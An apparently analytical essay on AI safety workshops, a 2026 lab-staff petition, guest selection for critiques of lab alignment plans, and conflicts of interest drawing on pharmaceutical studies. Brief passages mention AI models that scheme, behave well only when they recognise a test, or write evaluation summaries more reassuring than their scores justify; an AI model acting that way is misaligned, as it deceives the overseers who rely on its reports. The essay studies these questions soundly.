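On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, the largest joint action by lab staff so far. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A first-day copy of the signatory list has 1,134 entries, including 267 people who withheld their names. The signatories included 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI and 191 of Google.

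Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the number of signatures had passed 1,200 by the next day. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi quotes a rough tally, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Senior people signed at a much higher rate, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

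Two outside organisations, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. It is unclear whether any workshop or dinner contributed to it. At least four signatories had spoken at the Alignment Workshops or helped to plan one: Rohin Shah, Rory Greig and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind and Sam Bowman of Anthropic. But all four work on safety, which would make them likely to attend such a workshop and to sign such a statement. A better test would compare safety staff who had attended with similar colleagues at the same company who had not, though those who chose to go may already have been more worried.

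The statement's timing also has other explanations. The companies had already taken a similar position, so their employees took little risk by signing. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* describes a June post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic had published a similar argument the week before. OpenAI then disclosed the Hugging Face break-in one week before the statement appeared. The organisers had probably started collecting names by then, but the news must have made it easier to get more.

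The signatures are weak evidence of what people believed, because people who disagreed with each other could accept the same text. thezvi, who supports the statement, points out that it separated preparing to slow down from slowing down, avoided the word "pause" and didn't spell out how bad the danger might be. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed although he did not know whether or when a slowdown might be necessary. Jacob Coxon signed six weeks before he publicly resigned from Anthropic. The two evidently wanted the same tools for different reasons and with different urgency.

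Politicians responded within weeks. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), the US congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the petition on 4 August and called for mandatory rules. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the sponsors of three state laws on advanced AI urged the labs on 3 September to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". Both statements cited incidents in which AI models had hacked real organisations, which the state sponsors called a "warning shot". The politicians might well have responded to these incidents without any petition.

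The labs' own conduct is harder to interpret. The day after the statement appeared, Altman said he had discussed the need to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Around the same time, according to thezvi, he said on a podcast that OpenAI had at least partly halted work to deal with severe alignment problems. The halt is a real change in conduct, but the break-in explains it better than a petition about future tools does. The promises to admit embedded assessors came only in September, after Coxon's resignation had added to the pressure on executives. The statement may have contributed by showing managers how many employees were worried, but nobody outside the companies can say how much it contributed.

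### A study that organisers could run

No organiser of the meetings described so far appears to have published data on what the meetings changed. The votes from FAR.AI's deception workshop come closest, but participants voted only once, so the results show their views but not whether the workshop changed them. The Singapore Consensus and the Conjecture transcripts have the same limitation.

A useful study would probably cost little compared with running the workshops. Workshops turn away many applicants, so where organisers think several are equally suitable, they could fill the remaining places by lottery and follow both those who get a place and those who don't. Both groups would forecast the same concrete events two weeks before the workshop, a month after it and a year after it, and explain any changes in their forecasts. Because both groups would read the same news, a difference between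 them would be hard to attribute to a new model or a scandal.

A single workshop would have too few participants for organisers to detect anything but a large change. A simple comparison would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the average in Paluck and colleagues' review. It would need nearly 1,600 in each group to have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, so organisers would have to combine results from several years to find a small change.

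Senior lab staff would probably refuse to enter a lottery, but organisers could still randomise whom they meet. The app that guests use to book conversations could suggest a few partners at random. A year later, researchers could check whether the suggested pairs had written papers, shared data, run tests or made public statements together more often than other pairs. A workshop with 200 guests has 19,900 possible pairs, so there would be plenty to compare.

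Company decisions would need a different method, because there are few of them and most are confidential. Before the workshop, lab staff could list the safety decisions their teams expect to make in the next six months, predict the likely outcome of each, and leave the list with someone both sides trust. After six months they would record what happened and why. People like to think that a trip was worthwhile, so the researchers should also question a colleague who did not attend and, where possible, check documents from the time. To keep the details private, the lab could let the researchers publish only how many decisions changed and how many of those changes they could link to the meeting from the evidence.

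Organisers and their funders have an interest in finding that the events work, so organisers should publish their analysis plan before the first workshop and commit to releasing the results even if they show no change.

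## Who should attend and what skills they need

Organisers who allocate places by lottery still have to decide who is suitable, which depends on what the meeting is for. If they want lab staff and critics to start working together, they should invite people with similar jobs who can come back the following year. A public critique needs people who understand the proposal and will put their names to what they write. To get a promise out of a company, organisers have to invite someone with the authority to make one. Campaigners drafting a declaration may not want the companies there at all, as the organisers of the New Orleans meeting in January 2026 did not.

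### Technical participants

Model builders, the engineers who train and run AI models, know which parts of an alignment proposal are practical. They can estimate how much computing power a method would need and predict what will break when a small experiment becomes a full training run. Outsiders can't look most of this up. Builders need deep and recent knowledge of training, because practice changes quickly, but they don't need to know much alignment theory.

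Developers who build products on other companies' models see failures that those companies may miss. The organisers of the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, a one-day meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, deliberately included them. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) explains that such developers are often the last people who can turn a safety recommendation into something that works. It gives the example of speech-to-text software for recording medical consultations, where researchers found violent language, racial commentary and imaginary treatments in the resulting patient records. Someone who tested only the underlying model might not have realised how much harm such errors could do in a hospital.

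Safety researchers are most useful for designing experiments. They know how earlier methods failed and can plan an experiment that distinguishes between two explanations for the same result, such as a model behaving well because its training worked or because it recognises that it is being tested. Those who attend should have run such experiments themselves, preferably on recent models.

Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and they know how much a result depends on how it was measured. An evaluator might question a lab's evidence by raising a point like Noam Brown's warning in Seoul that a small computing budget can hide a large improvement. Evaluators need statistics and practical testing experience more than theory.

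Outside theorists look for assumptions that a proposal's authors haven't noticed. They don't always need inside information to do this. Akash Wasil saw just from reading OpenAI's 2022 plan that it assumed the company would use its AI assistant mainly for alignment. But theorists do need to know enough about training to say which step of a plan an objection applies to, or the builders will struggle to answer it.

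Organizers may want to limit the number of theorists they invite. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, and nine of them thought the field relied too much on certain abstract arguments. Evan Hubinger defended the older theoretical work, saying that researchers at the time had no capable models to experiment on, but that the best work had since become empirical. If he was right, theorists should be a minority at a meeting about today's models, though planning for much more capable systems still requires people who can reason about what can't yet be tested.

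### Non-technical participants

A facilitator keeps a disagreement productive. Guest and colleagues list three things a facilitator can add to a discussion, drawing on Peter Jones, who wrote a handbook on track II. The first is a fact or concept that some participants lack, such as a recent experimental result. The second is an interpretation of what people are saying, especially when they use the same word differently, as Paul Christiano and Gabriel Alfour seemed to do with "alignment work". The third is an observation about how the discussion is going, for example that each side is waiting for the other to concede first.

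Almost anyone experienced in running meetings can make the last kind of observation, but the other two require technical knowledge. Organisers could therefore pair a professional facilitator with a researcher who can follow the argument. Jones thinks facilitators should treat everyone fairly but may express strong views. Expressing them seems risky at a public critique, where a lab could use the facilitator's opinion as a reason to dismiss the result. Someone with strong views on the proposal should probably attend as an ordinary participant.

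Someone other than the facilitator should record the cruxes, because few people can guide an argument and write it down accurately at the same time. The recorder might write, for example, that a named critic will withdraw the objection "human review won't work" if expert reviewers, with AI assistance, catch at least 95 of 100 planted errors. The objection alone is too vague to be worth recording. The recorder should read each note back to both sides before they leave so they can correct it. Recording takes more technical knowledge than facilitating, since a small difference in wording can change a claim's meaning. A doctoral student in machine learning could do it well.

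Policy specialists work out what institutions can do about a finding. If participants accept Brown's warning about computing budgets, a policy specialist might ask which regulator could require developers to report results at several budgets, whether smaller companies could afford it, and how anyone would check. The specialist needs to understand what a test measures and where it can mislead, but doesn't need to know how to run one.

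Lawyers can explain which confidentiality agreements bind the guests and what employees of competing labs may discuss without breaking competition law. They don't need to know much about machine learning. It helps to consult them before the meeting as well as during it, because a lawyer who raises a problem halfway through a session can only stop the conversation.

A social scientist may question things that engineers take for granted. Gillian Hadfield told McLean that many AI safety researchers misunderstand norms because they don't consult the social sciences. Researchers tend to speak of "human values" as a fixed list that everyone shares, whereas social scientists see norms as something people produce through their behaviour towards each other. Her example was mask-wearing signs that stayed up after the rule had lapsed in practice. Most people could tell that the rule no longer applied,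 but that it might still apply in a hospital. A plan to train a model on written rules would have to account for this difference between a written rule and the norm people follow. To make such a point usefully, a social scientist has to know roughly how training turns human judgements into a model's behaviour.

Worker representatives know what can happen to employees who raise objections. Many safety plans assume that staff will notice a problem and that the company will then stop. A union officer can ask who has the right to stop a training run and what protects an employee who does. Unions have wanted a place in these discussions for some time. British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI* reports on an open letter released for the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The letter's more than 100 signatories included the AFL-CIO, an American labour federation that represents 60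 unions.

Worker representatives may need training first. In June 2026 Spain's labour minister, Yolanda Díaz, said at Oxford that untrained representatives could not negotiate with technology companies on equal terms (EFE's *Díaz pide regular la IA para evitar concentración de poder*). WiredGov's *Workers and Machines #2*, a trade union newsletter, describes a project in which Britain's Communication Workers Union developed its own AI expertise and trained representatives in telecoms and financial services. That expertise is mostly about AI in ordinary workplaces, so a representative at an alignment meeting would also need a briefing on the proposal.

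Organisers are responsible for confidentiality. Before the meeting, they should ask each guest which subjects are off limits and put one person in charge of the notes. During the meeting, they have to interrupt anyone who gets close to revealing a trade secret, which is awkward if the speaker is eminent. They also need enough technical judgement to choose the guests, or a committee that has it.

### Who can speak and who can commit

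Senior people can make commitments for a company but often can't speak freely, while junior researchers tend to have the opposite problem. Companies usually send policy executives to official events. For a hearing on 13 October 2026, a British parliamentary committee scheduled Daniel Kokotajlo and three other outside experts for one session and witnesses from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for the next. Three of the four company witnesses had "policy" in their job titles, according to the notice for UK Parliament's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). Policy executives can state a company's position with authority, but many probably couldn't explain how a particular training run went wrong.

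Inviting people who can make commitments doesn't guarantee that they will make specific ones. Anthropic's Liam Booth-Smith, one of the witnesses mentioned above, also represented the company at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, when King Charles launched a set of principles for AI. Executives from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon were there too. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes one principle, that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The principles aren't meant to shape future regulation, and it is hard to think of a decision that this one would clearly forbid.

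Researchers who attend in a personal capacity can discuss problems in more detail, though many are still cautious, as the number of anonymous signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* suggests. Former employees may speak more openly, but their knowledge goes out of date. McLean also notes that some are bound for life by contracts that limit what they can say about an old employer.

For a technical critique, the best compromise may be to invite the head of a research team. Team leads usually understand the work and can promise some of their staff's time, for example to run an experiment by March. If organisers want a broader commitment, they could ask an executive to agree in writing beforehand that the company will answer the critique by a set date. The executive then doesn't have to attend, and junior staff may talk more freely as a result.

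### Choosing critics

Guest and colleagues recommend people who see a problem realistically, want to solve it and are willing to look beyond official positions. They should also be well connected, get on with others, follow the meeting's rules and have a reputation for honesty. These criteria come largely from experience of talks between hostile groups, where an angry participant can end the process. Organisers of a critique should apply them with more care, because choosing people who get on with others can easily exclude those who would say something unwelcome.

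A critic can be very harsh and still be constructive, as long as they make objections specific enough for someone to answer and accept a good answer. In the 2022 argument over OpenAI's plan, John Wentworth thought reviewers would fail badly, but he and Christiano still agreed on where their disagreement lay. A hostile critic would have kept changing the objection, while a compliant one would have accepted the company's first reply, perhaps to get another invitation.

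Organisers can test for this before they send invitations. They could ask each candidate for a page on their strongest objection to the proposal and the evidence that would make them drop that objection, and ask the lab's staff what would make them abandon the proposal. Some excellent critics will require very strong evidence, which is fine as long as they can say what it would be. Organisers can also look at past behaviour. A candidate who has publicly conceded one point to a lab and refused to concede another is probably neither hostile nor compliant.

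If meetings recur, organisers should replace some of the critics. Earlier participants remember what everyone predicted, but they may have grown tired of an objection that is still correct. In the handbook that Guest and colleagues draw on, Jones also points out that new guests can bring expertise the group turns out to need. Keeping about half the group would retain people who remember the earlier predictions and leave room for people who haven't heard the standard replies.

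### Three guest lists compared

The Columbia Convening has the best-documented guest list of the three meetings compared here. Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* names 51 people, including academics, government officials, a lawyer and a professional facilitator, Alix Dunn. Two worked for Meta and one each for Google DeepMind, Mistral and Cohere, but no one listed OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer.

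Preparation probably mattered as much as the choice of guests. A working group spent six weeks writing a 40-page background paper, which gave the other participants something definite to discuss. Mozilla says the group had twelve members, although its list marks 16. The meeting produced a research agenda for the French government's AI summit in February 2025, an inventory of safety tools for open models, and a plan for improving the filters that block harmful content. Will Hawkins of Google DeepMind, Joseph Spisak of Meta and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which often criticises large technology companies, all put their names to the proceedings. Lab staff and a critic can therefore sign the same document, at least when it includes no judgment of anyone's plan.

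Many of the guests built or studied open models, so they suited that task but would have been the wrong people to assess a plan by OpenAI. The hosts, Mozilla and Columbia, had also taken a side in advance by coordinating a 2023 open letter which argued that openness was "an antidote not a poison". It is therefore not very surprising that François and colleagues conclude that openness can improve safety.

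The New York workshop on 13 October 2025 was far smaller. AI Safety Connect's *AI Safety Frontier Lab Coordination Workshop* (2025) limited attendance to ten technical practitioners from labs, independent research groups and organisations working on verification or standards. They attended to give advice, not to represent their employers. In one session, they discussed what would make future workshops useful. The other was about how to define and verify "red lines", limits that AI developers should never cross. It lasted 45 minutes, or four and a half minutes each for ten people. This was enough for a pilot meant to design a larger series, but hardly enough to settle a technical question. The organisers didn't publish a list of participants, so outsiders can't tell how many labs took part.

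The Westminster conference on 20 November 2026 had 100 places for policymakers, lab staff, unions and scholars. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and Harvard Law School's Center for Labor and a Just Economy convened it to discuss how AI lab employees can influence what their companies do. Democratic Intelligence's *AI: Worker Voice as Critical Internal Condition* (2026) lists speakers including John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union, the president of the European trade union body Eurocadres, several law professors, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI. Díaz was due to speak at the closing session, where the organisers planned a public pledge.

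The conference was fully booked the day before, so it very likely took place, but nobody seems to have published an account of it or the text of a pledge by early December. The guest list suited the subject, because union officers and employment lawyers know how to protect staff who raise concerns. Few of the speakers just named could have judged whether an alignment method works, but the conference didn't require that.

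### A narrow circle

Organisers tend to invite people they already know, and in this field many of those people know each other. *What holds AI safety together?* (2026), a study by doctoral students in social science, maps co-authorship across 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. Chains of shared papers connect more than 95% of the authors. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind published the most papers, but their staff wrote mostly with each other, so the companies were less central than leading universities on a measure that rewards collaboration with well-connected partners.

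A small group of people links the labs to everyone else. The students calculated how often each author lies on the shortest chain between two others. Fewer than 10% of authors had different affiliations on different papers, yet they made up over 60% of those above the 75th percentile on this measure. Fewer than a sixth of all authors can therefore have scored above that threshold, probably because most appear on a single paper, which gives them a score of zero. Most authors with several affiliations had moved between sectors in mid-career.

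People who have worked both at AI companies and in independent safety research make good facilitators and recorders, because they understand how both sides talk. Christopher Knutsen, who spoke at Westminster, works for FAR.AI and used to manage research programmes at Google DeepMind. But if organisers rely on such people for every meeting, the same few will decide which disagreements get attention, and their former employers may still influence their judgement.

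The study is weaker evidence that the field as a whole is narrow. The students chose the papers by hand, starting from landmark works and expert reading lists, so they were bound to find a core of people who cite and work with each other. A sociologist who studies AI companies but publishes elsewhere wouldn't appear. Commenters thought 200 papers were too few and pointed out that one fellowship programme alone, MATS, had contributed to about 185 papers. Fellows often work with mentors from other institutions and may list their university as their affiliation, which could make universities look more central than they are. The students agreed that this needed checking.

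McLean's interviews suggest the same. Eight of the 17 experts called the field too insular. Two of them thought it had dismissed researchers who work on present-day harms such as racism, two wanted more contact with universities, two said computer scientists undervalued other disciplines, and two complained about jargon. Four of the 17 thought too many people adopted the opinions of a few leaders, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky and Christiano also took a large part in the published debates of 2022.

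These were insiders criticising their own field, which makes the complaint more believable. But everyone McLean interviewed already took the risk of an AI catastrophe at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available. The interviews also date from 2023 and early 2024. They are a good reason to reserve places for people from outside the usual circle, but they can't show how much those people would add.

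### Thirty seats for a two-day critique

Suppose a lab has published a plan to have AI systems do most of its alignment research, and an independent organiser wants a signed critique of it. The organiser could allocate 30 seats as follows.

| Group | Seats | Reason |
|---|---:|---|
| The lab that wrote the plan | 5 | Two authors to explain it, an engineer who would carry it out, an evaluator who knows the internal results, and a team lead who can promise staff time |
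| Other labs | 2 | Builders who can tell whether the plan depends on one company's models or methods |
| Independent safety researchers | 4 | To turn objections into experiments that the lab could run |
| Outside evaluators | 4 | To judge the lab's evidence, with at least one from a government institute that has tested several companies' models |
| Outside theorists | 4 | To look for unstated assumptions; at least two should expect the plan to fail |
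| Researchers from other fields | 2 | A statistician and a computer security specialist who haven't absorbed the field's habits |
| Social scientist | 1 | To examine how people would really review large amounts of AI-written research |
| Policy specialist | 1 | To work out which conclusions a regulator or funder could act on |
| Lawyer | 1 | To settle confidentiality and competition questions before they interrupt the discussion |
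| Worker representative | 1 | To ask what happens to an employee who wants to stop the work |
| Facilitators | 2 | One for each of two parallel groups |
| Recorders | 2 | One for each group, both with technical training |
| Organiser | 1 | To manage the notes, the schedule and publication |

Lab employees have seven seats and outside technical experts have 14, so the meeting can split into two groups without lab staff dominating either. Each group would have ten or eleven technical members, few enough for everyone to speak. At least five of the outside experts should be new to the organiser's events, and no outside institution should have more than two of the 14 seats. The lab can suggest names, but the organiser should make the final choice.

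Including a worker representative makes sense here because the plan depends on employees reviewing what AI systems produce and reporting problems, but it is the easiest choice of attendee to dispute. If the lab had proposed only a new way to detect deception inside a model, another evaluator would be more useful. Another evaluator would also be more useful than the policy specialist if nobody intends to make recommendations to governments.

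Two days leave little time to learn the plan, so everyone should read it and send in a written objection or question beforehand. On the first day, the groups could identify the plan's assumptions and choose the ones that matter most. On the second day, they could design tests and draft the critique, and the team lead could say which tests the lab is willing to run. Participants who disagree with the draft should be able to sign a dissent instead.

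An organiser with only ten seats could invite three people from the lab, two theorists, two evaluators, one safety researcher, one facilitator and one recorder. This group could still produce a decent technical critique, and the lawyer and the policy specialist could read the draft afterwards.

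## Whether contact compromises independent researchers

Many of the people who could fill those 30 seats have some tie to the lab whose plan they would judge. Some used to work there, some would like to, and some live with a member of its staff. A tie like this is a reason to look for bias, but proving bias requires showing that the tie changed a judgement. A draft critique that became milder after a grant arrived would be good evidence, and so would a trial in which reviewers with ties rated the same proposal more favourably than reviewers without them. People who study AI safety have documented many ties but have hardly tested for bias. Medicine has better evidence, because American drug companies have to report what they pay doctors, and researchers can compare the payments with what the doctors prescribe.

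### Five routes to capture

Funding is the most obvious threat to independence. A lab can pay a critic through a contract, or the money can come indirectly, from donors who own shares in AI companies. A nonprofit that hopes to renew a grant might write that a company's plan needs more work when the nonprofit's own researchers think the plan has failed. In most cases, though, the effect probably comes earlier, when the nonprofit picks a project it knows the funder likes and so never examines the plan. Nobody has to tell the researchers to do this, and they may sincerely believe they chose the better project.

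The prospect of a job can also influence individual researchers. The average doctoral student in computer science receives about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. A student who hopes to apply there may leave their name off a critique, or send it privately to the person it concerns, so the public doesn't learn of the problem. Professors can be influenced too. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, observe that academics constantly move to company labs and back.

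Outsiders who test unreleased models depend on the companies for access. An evaluator may worry that after a damaging report the next model will arrive late or not at all, and so may accept milder wording when the company comments on a draft. A contract can also block criticism altogether. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, which gave METR no right to tell anyone outside the labs what it had found. University researchers who work with a lab usually need its approval to publish, according to Strauss and colleagues, and some will avoid subjects they expect the company to block. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's own staff reasoned this way, seeing little point in working on a paper that might never be cleared.

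Most people feel some obligation to return even a small favour, and hospitality can include meals, travel, hotel rooms and invitations to pleasant places. A researcher who has enjoyed a company's dinner may ask a gentler question the next morning, or save the hard one for a private conversation. Philanthropy pays for most of the Alignment Workshops, so guests there don't owe the labs for their meals. But they may still want another invitation, which gives them a reason to avoid arguments if they think the organisers dislike conflict.

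Friendship and partnership are harder to regulate, because they are often the reason people do good work together. It is unpleasant to call a friend's research careless in print, and easy to assume that the friend has a good answer. If a researcher criticises the lab where their partner works, readers may suspect that the partner supplied the information, so the researcher may avoid the subject even when all their evidence is public. In *Characterizing the interaction between physicians, pharmacists and pharmaceutical representatives*, an interview study in a middle-income country, one doctor counted some drug representatives as friends and insisted that this did not affect prescriptions. Another found it very hard to refuse to prescribe a company's drugs after it had given support. Both may have described themselves accurately, so a general rule about friends will be too strict for some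 people and too lax for others.

### Ties and bias in AI safety

Transformer gives the fullest account of the field's close connections. Much of the money for AI safety comes from a small circle of donors linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The same people move between labs, nonprofits and funders, and many of them live near each other in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from AI labs, and METR began as a project of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Christiano had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government's centre for testing AI models. He is married to someone who was then a senior adviser at the funder Coefficient Giving.

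The people Transformer interviewed generally thought that everyone handled these ties in good faith. Transformer concludes that the ties create at least the appearance of conflicts of interest. This modest claim seems right. The article also illustrates why a tie proves little, since Transformer published the criticism even though it discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

Some of the article's examples concern the choice of research topics. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, "misguided", and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. If he is right, funding has drawn researchers towards a method Anthropic's leaders favour, without anyone suppressing criticism. But many people find the method promising for scientific reasons,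 and the article doesn't show how much of the enthusiasm comes from those reasons and how much from the money.

Close ties can also lead researchers to exaggerate the danger. A paper on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, raises the concern that a tight-knit group of researchers who already expect dangerous AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour, as some scientists did 50 years ago when they tried to teach apes language. The paper is quoted in Transformer. A critic could lose standing by concluding that a lab's plan is sound if their friends and donors all fear AI. Organisers who ask only about ties to companies will miss this pressure.

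Funding is easier to check than friendship because some organisations publish their donors. Epoch AI, a research group that compares the abilities of different companies' models, lists a grant of $22,732,096 from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 on its *Funders* page. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. This indirectly connects Epoch to a company whose models it tests. To find out whether the connection has caused any bias, someone could check whether Epoch rates Anthropic's models more highly than testers with other funders do.

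*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay on a newsletter site, describes a closer connection. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation that became Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. The essay found no evidence that his job had influenced Coefficient's grants, but says no mechanism exists to make sure of this. Its figures should be treated with caution because it gives $336 million in one place as Coefficient's spending on AI safety and in another as its spending on all causes.

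Strauss and colleagues conducted a larger and more systematic study, but of a different question. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Using an AI model, they classified 1,178 of these as research on safety or reliability. They also searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and harms, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. After adjusting for shared authorship, they found that only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 6% of the universities' papers dealt with these subjects. The universities produced 53 papers on misinformation, and the companies produced eight.

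Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy that gives future catastrophes priority over present harms. Either could explain the companies' choices, but universities, which don't sell chatbots, neglected the same subjects almost as much. One likely reason is that outsiders lack the companies' records of how people use their products. A keyword search will also miss papers that use other words. The main limitation is that the study counts topics, so it can't show whether a professor who had met company staff wrote a milder paper than one who hadn't.

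### What medicine has found

The best-known study of hospitality in medicine followed two drugs whose manufacturer invited doctors on free trips to symposia at sunny resorts. Orlowski and Wateska (1992), in *The effects of pharmaceutical firm enticements on physician prescribing patterns*, tracked hospital pharmacy records for 22 months before each symposium and 17 months after it. Average use of one drug rose from 81 units to 272, and of the other from 34 to 87. Use at large hospitals nationwide did not follow the same pattern, so a national trend is an unlikely explanation. Most of the doctors who attended had believed that the trip would not affect their prescribing.

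That last finding is the most important for AI safety, because independent researchers often say that they would never let a dinner influence them. They may sincerely believe this and still be wrong. But the study was observational, with no random assignment, and the Cato Institute's *Uncertain Diagnosis* objects that doctors who attend such events may already be thinking of changing what they prescribe. Doctors may also have learned something useful about the drugs, and a change in behaviour after a meeting is a bad sign only if the new behaviour is worse.

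DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues studied much smaller gifts in *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (2016). They analysed records for 279,669 American doctors and 63,524 payments connected with four brand-name drugs. Of these payments, 95% were meals, with an average value below $20. Doctors who had received a single meal promoting one of the drugs were more likely to choose it over its alternatives. The odds were 18% higher for a cholesterol drug, 52% and 70% higher for two blood pressure drugs, and more than twice as high for an antidepressant. Doctors who had received more meals, or more expensive ones, prescribed the drugs at still higher rates.

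The antidepressant made up only 0.6% of prescriptions in its class, so doubling the odds would add fewer than one prescription in every hundred. DeJong and colleagues describe their result as an association, not proof of cause and effect. The payment records ran from August to December 2013, but the prescription data covered all of 2013, so many of the prescriptions came before the meal. Sales staff may have bought meals for doctors who already prescribed the drug.

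*Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin* compared 102,590 doctors, statistically matched so that those who had received payments in 2016 resembled those who hadn't. In 2017 the paid doctors averaged 57.8 more insurance claims for long-acting insulin than the others, but their average had risen by only 2.4 claims more since 2016. Most of the gap therefore already existed in the year of the payments. Earlier payments may have helped to create it, or the companies may have chosen to pay doctors who prescribed a lot of insulin anyway. Someone who saw only the 57.8 figure could easily overestimate the effect of the payments.

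Other results are mixed. According to the review *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically*, doctors who had taken company money to attend symposia or do research were more likely to ask their hospital to stock the company's drugs. Company lunches and dinners had no significant link with such requests. In a study of sales visits described in a second review, *Association between physicians’ interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*, the first visit more than doubled the odds that a general practitioner would favour the drug, the second had a smaller effect, and the third made no detectable difference. The representatives may have called first on the practices most likely to favour the drug, which could explain the pattern. If the pattern is real, though, limiting the number of meetings will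 do less good than organisers might hope, because most of the influence comes early.

Evidence on research funding bears more directly on judgement. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second. Standard checks of the studies' methods didn't explain the difference, and the sponsored studies were better at concealing from participants and researchers who had received which treatment.

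Cochrane also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often. An AI evaluator under similar pressure might run every test correctly and report the scores honestly, then write a summary more reassuring than the scores justify. Anyone can easily check for this kind of bias by comparing a report's summary with its tables.

The newer study *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of trials with mixed funding. These comparisons are also observational, and companies probably pay for large trials mainly when they expect a product to work, which would raise their success rate even without bias.

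### How far the comparison holds

The Cochrane review is the best guide to cases in which a lab pays for an assessment of its own models, as Anthropic does with Accenture. In both medicine and AI, a company pays the people who judge its product, and they have some freedom in how they phrase the result. The effect of this funding could well be larger in AI, because evaluators are still developing their standards, while medical researchers work to established ones and have to register many trials in advance.

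Studies of the meals and trips that drug companies give doctors are weaker evidence about how workshops and dinners affect AI safety researchers. A sales representative invites a doctor in order to sell a drug, and the doctor loses almost nothing by choosing it over several similar pills. Lab staff at an Alignment Workshop have nothing comparable to sell, and many of their critics have built a reputation on opposing the companies and would lose their allies' respect if they changed their minds. Influence on researchers is also harder to measure, because prescriptions are easy to count but nobody has a record of the criticisms that researchers decided not to make.

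The problem may be worse in AI safety than in medicine. A job offer, a marriage or exclusive access to a model is a much bigger inducement than a $20 lunch. A drug company also has to win over thousands of doctors, but only a few dozen people are qualified to assess a lab's alignment plan, so a company could influence much of the debate by befriending a handful of them. The safest conclusion from medicine is that sincere professionals are poor judges of their own independence, but nobody knows how strongly a dinner affects an AI safety researcher.

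### Why disclosure isn't enough

Virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency*. Declaring interests takes little effort and lets everyone carry on as before, but it can also make advice worse.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, used jars of coins to test the effect of disclosing a conflict of interest. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the full design. The researchers divided 147 students into advisers and estimators. Advisers could examine each of six jars closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the value. They earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more for accurate guesses, but others earned more when the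 estimator guessed too high. In one version, a note in large type warned the estimator about this conflict, and in another there was no warning.

The jars contained $18.16 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested $16.48. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $20.16, and those whose conflict the note disclosed suggested $24.16. Estimators trusted the disclosed advice less, but they didn't lower their guesses enough to offset the extra $4. Disclosure raised their average error from $5.14 to $6.69.

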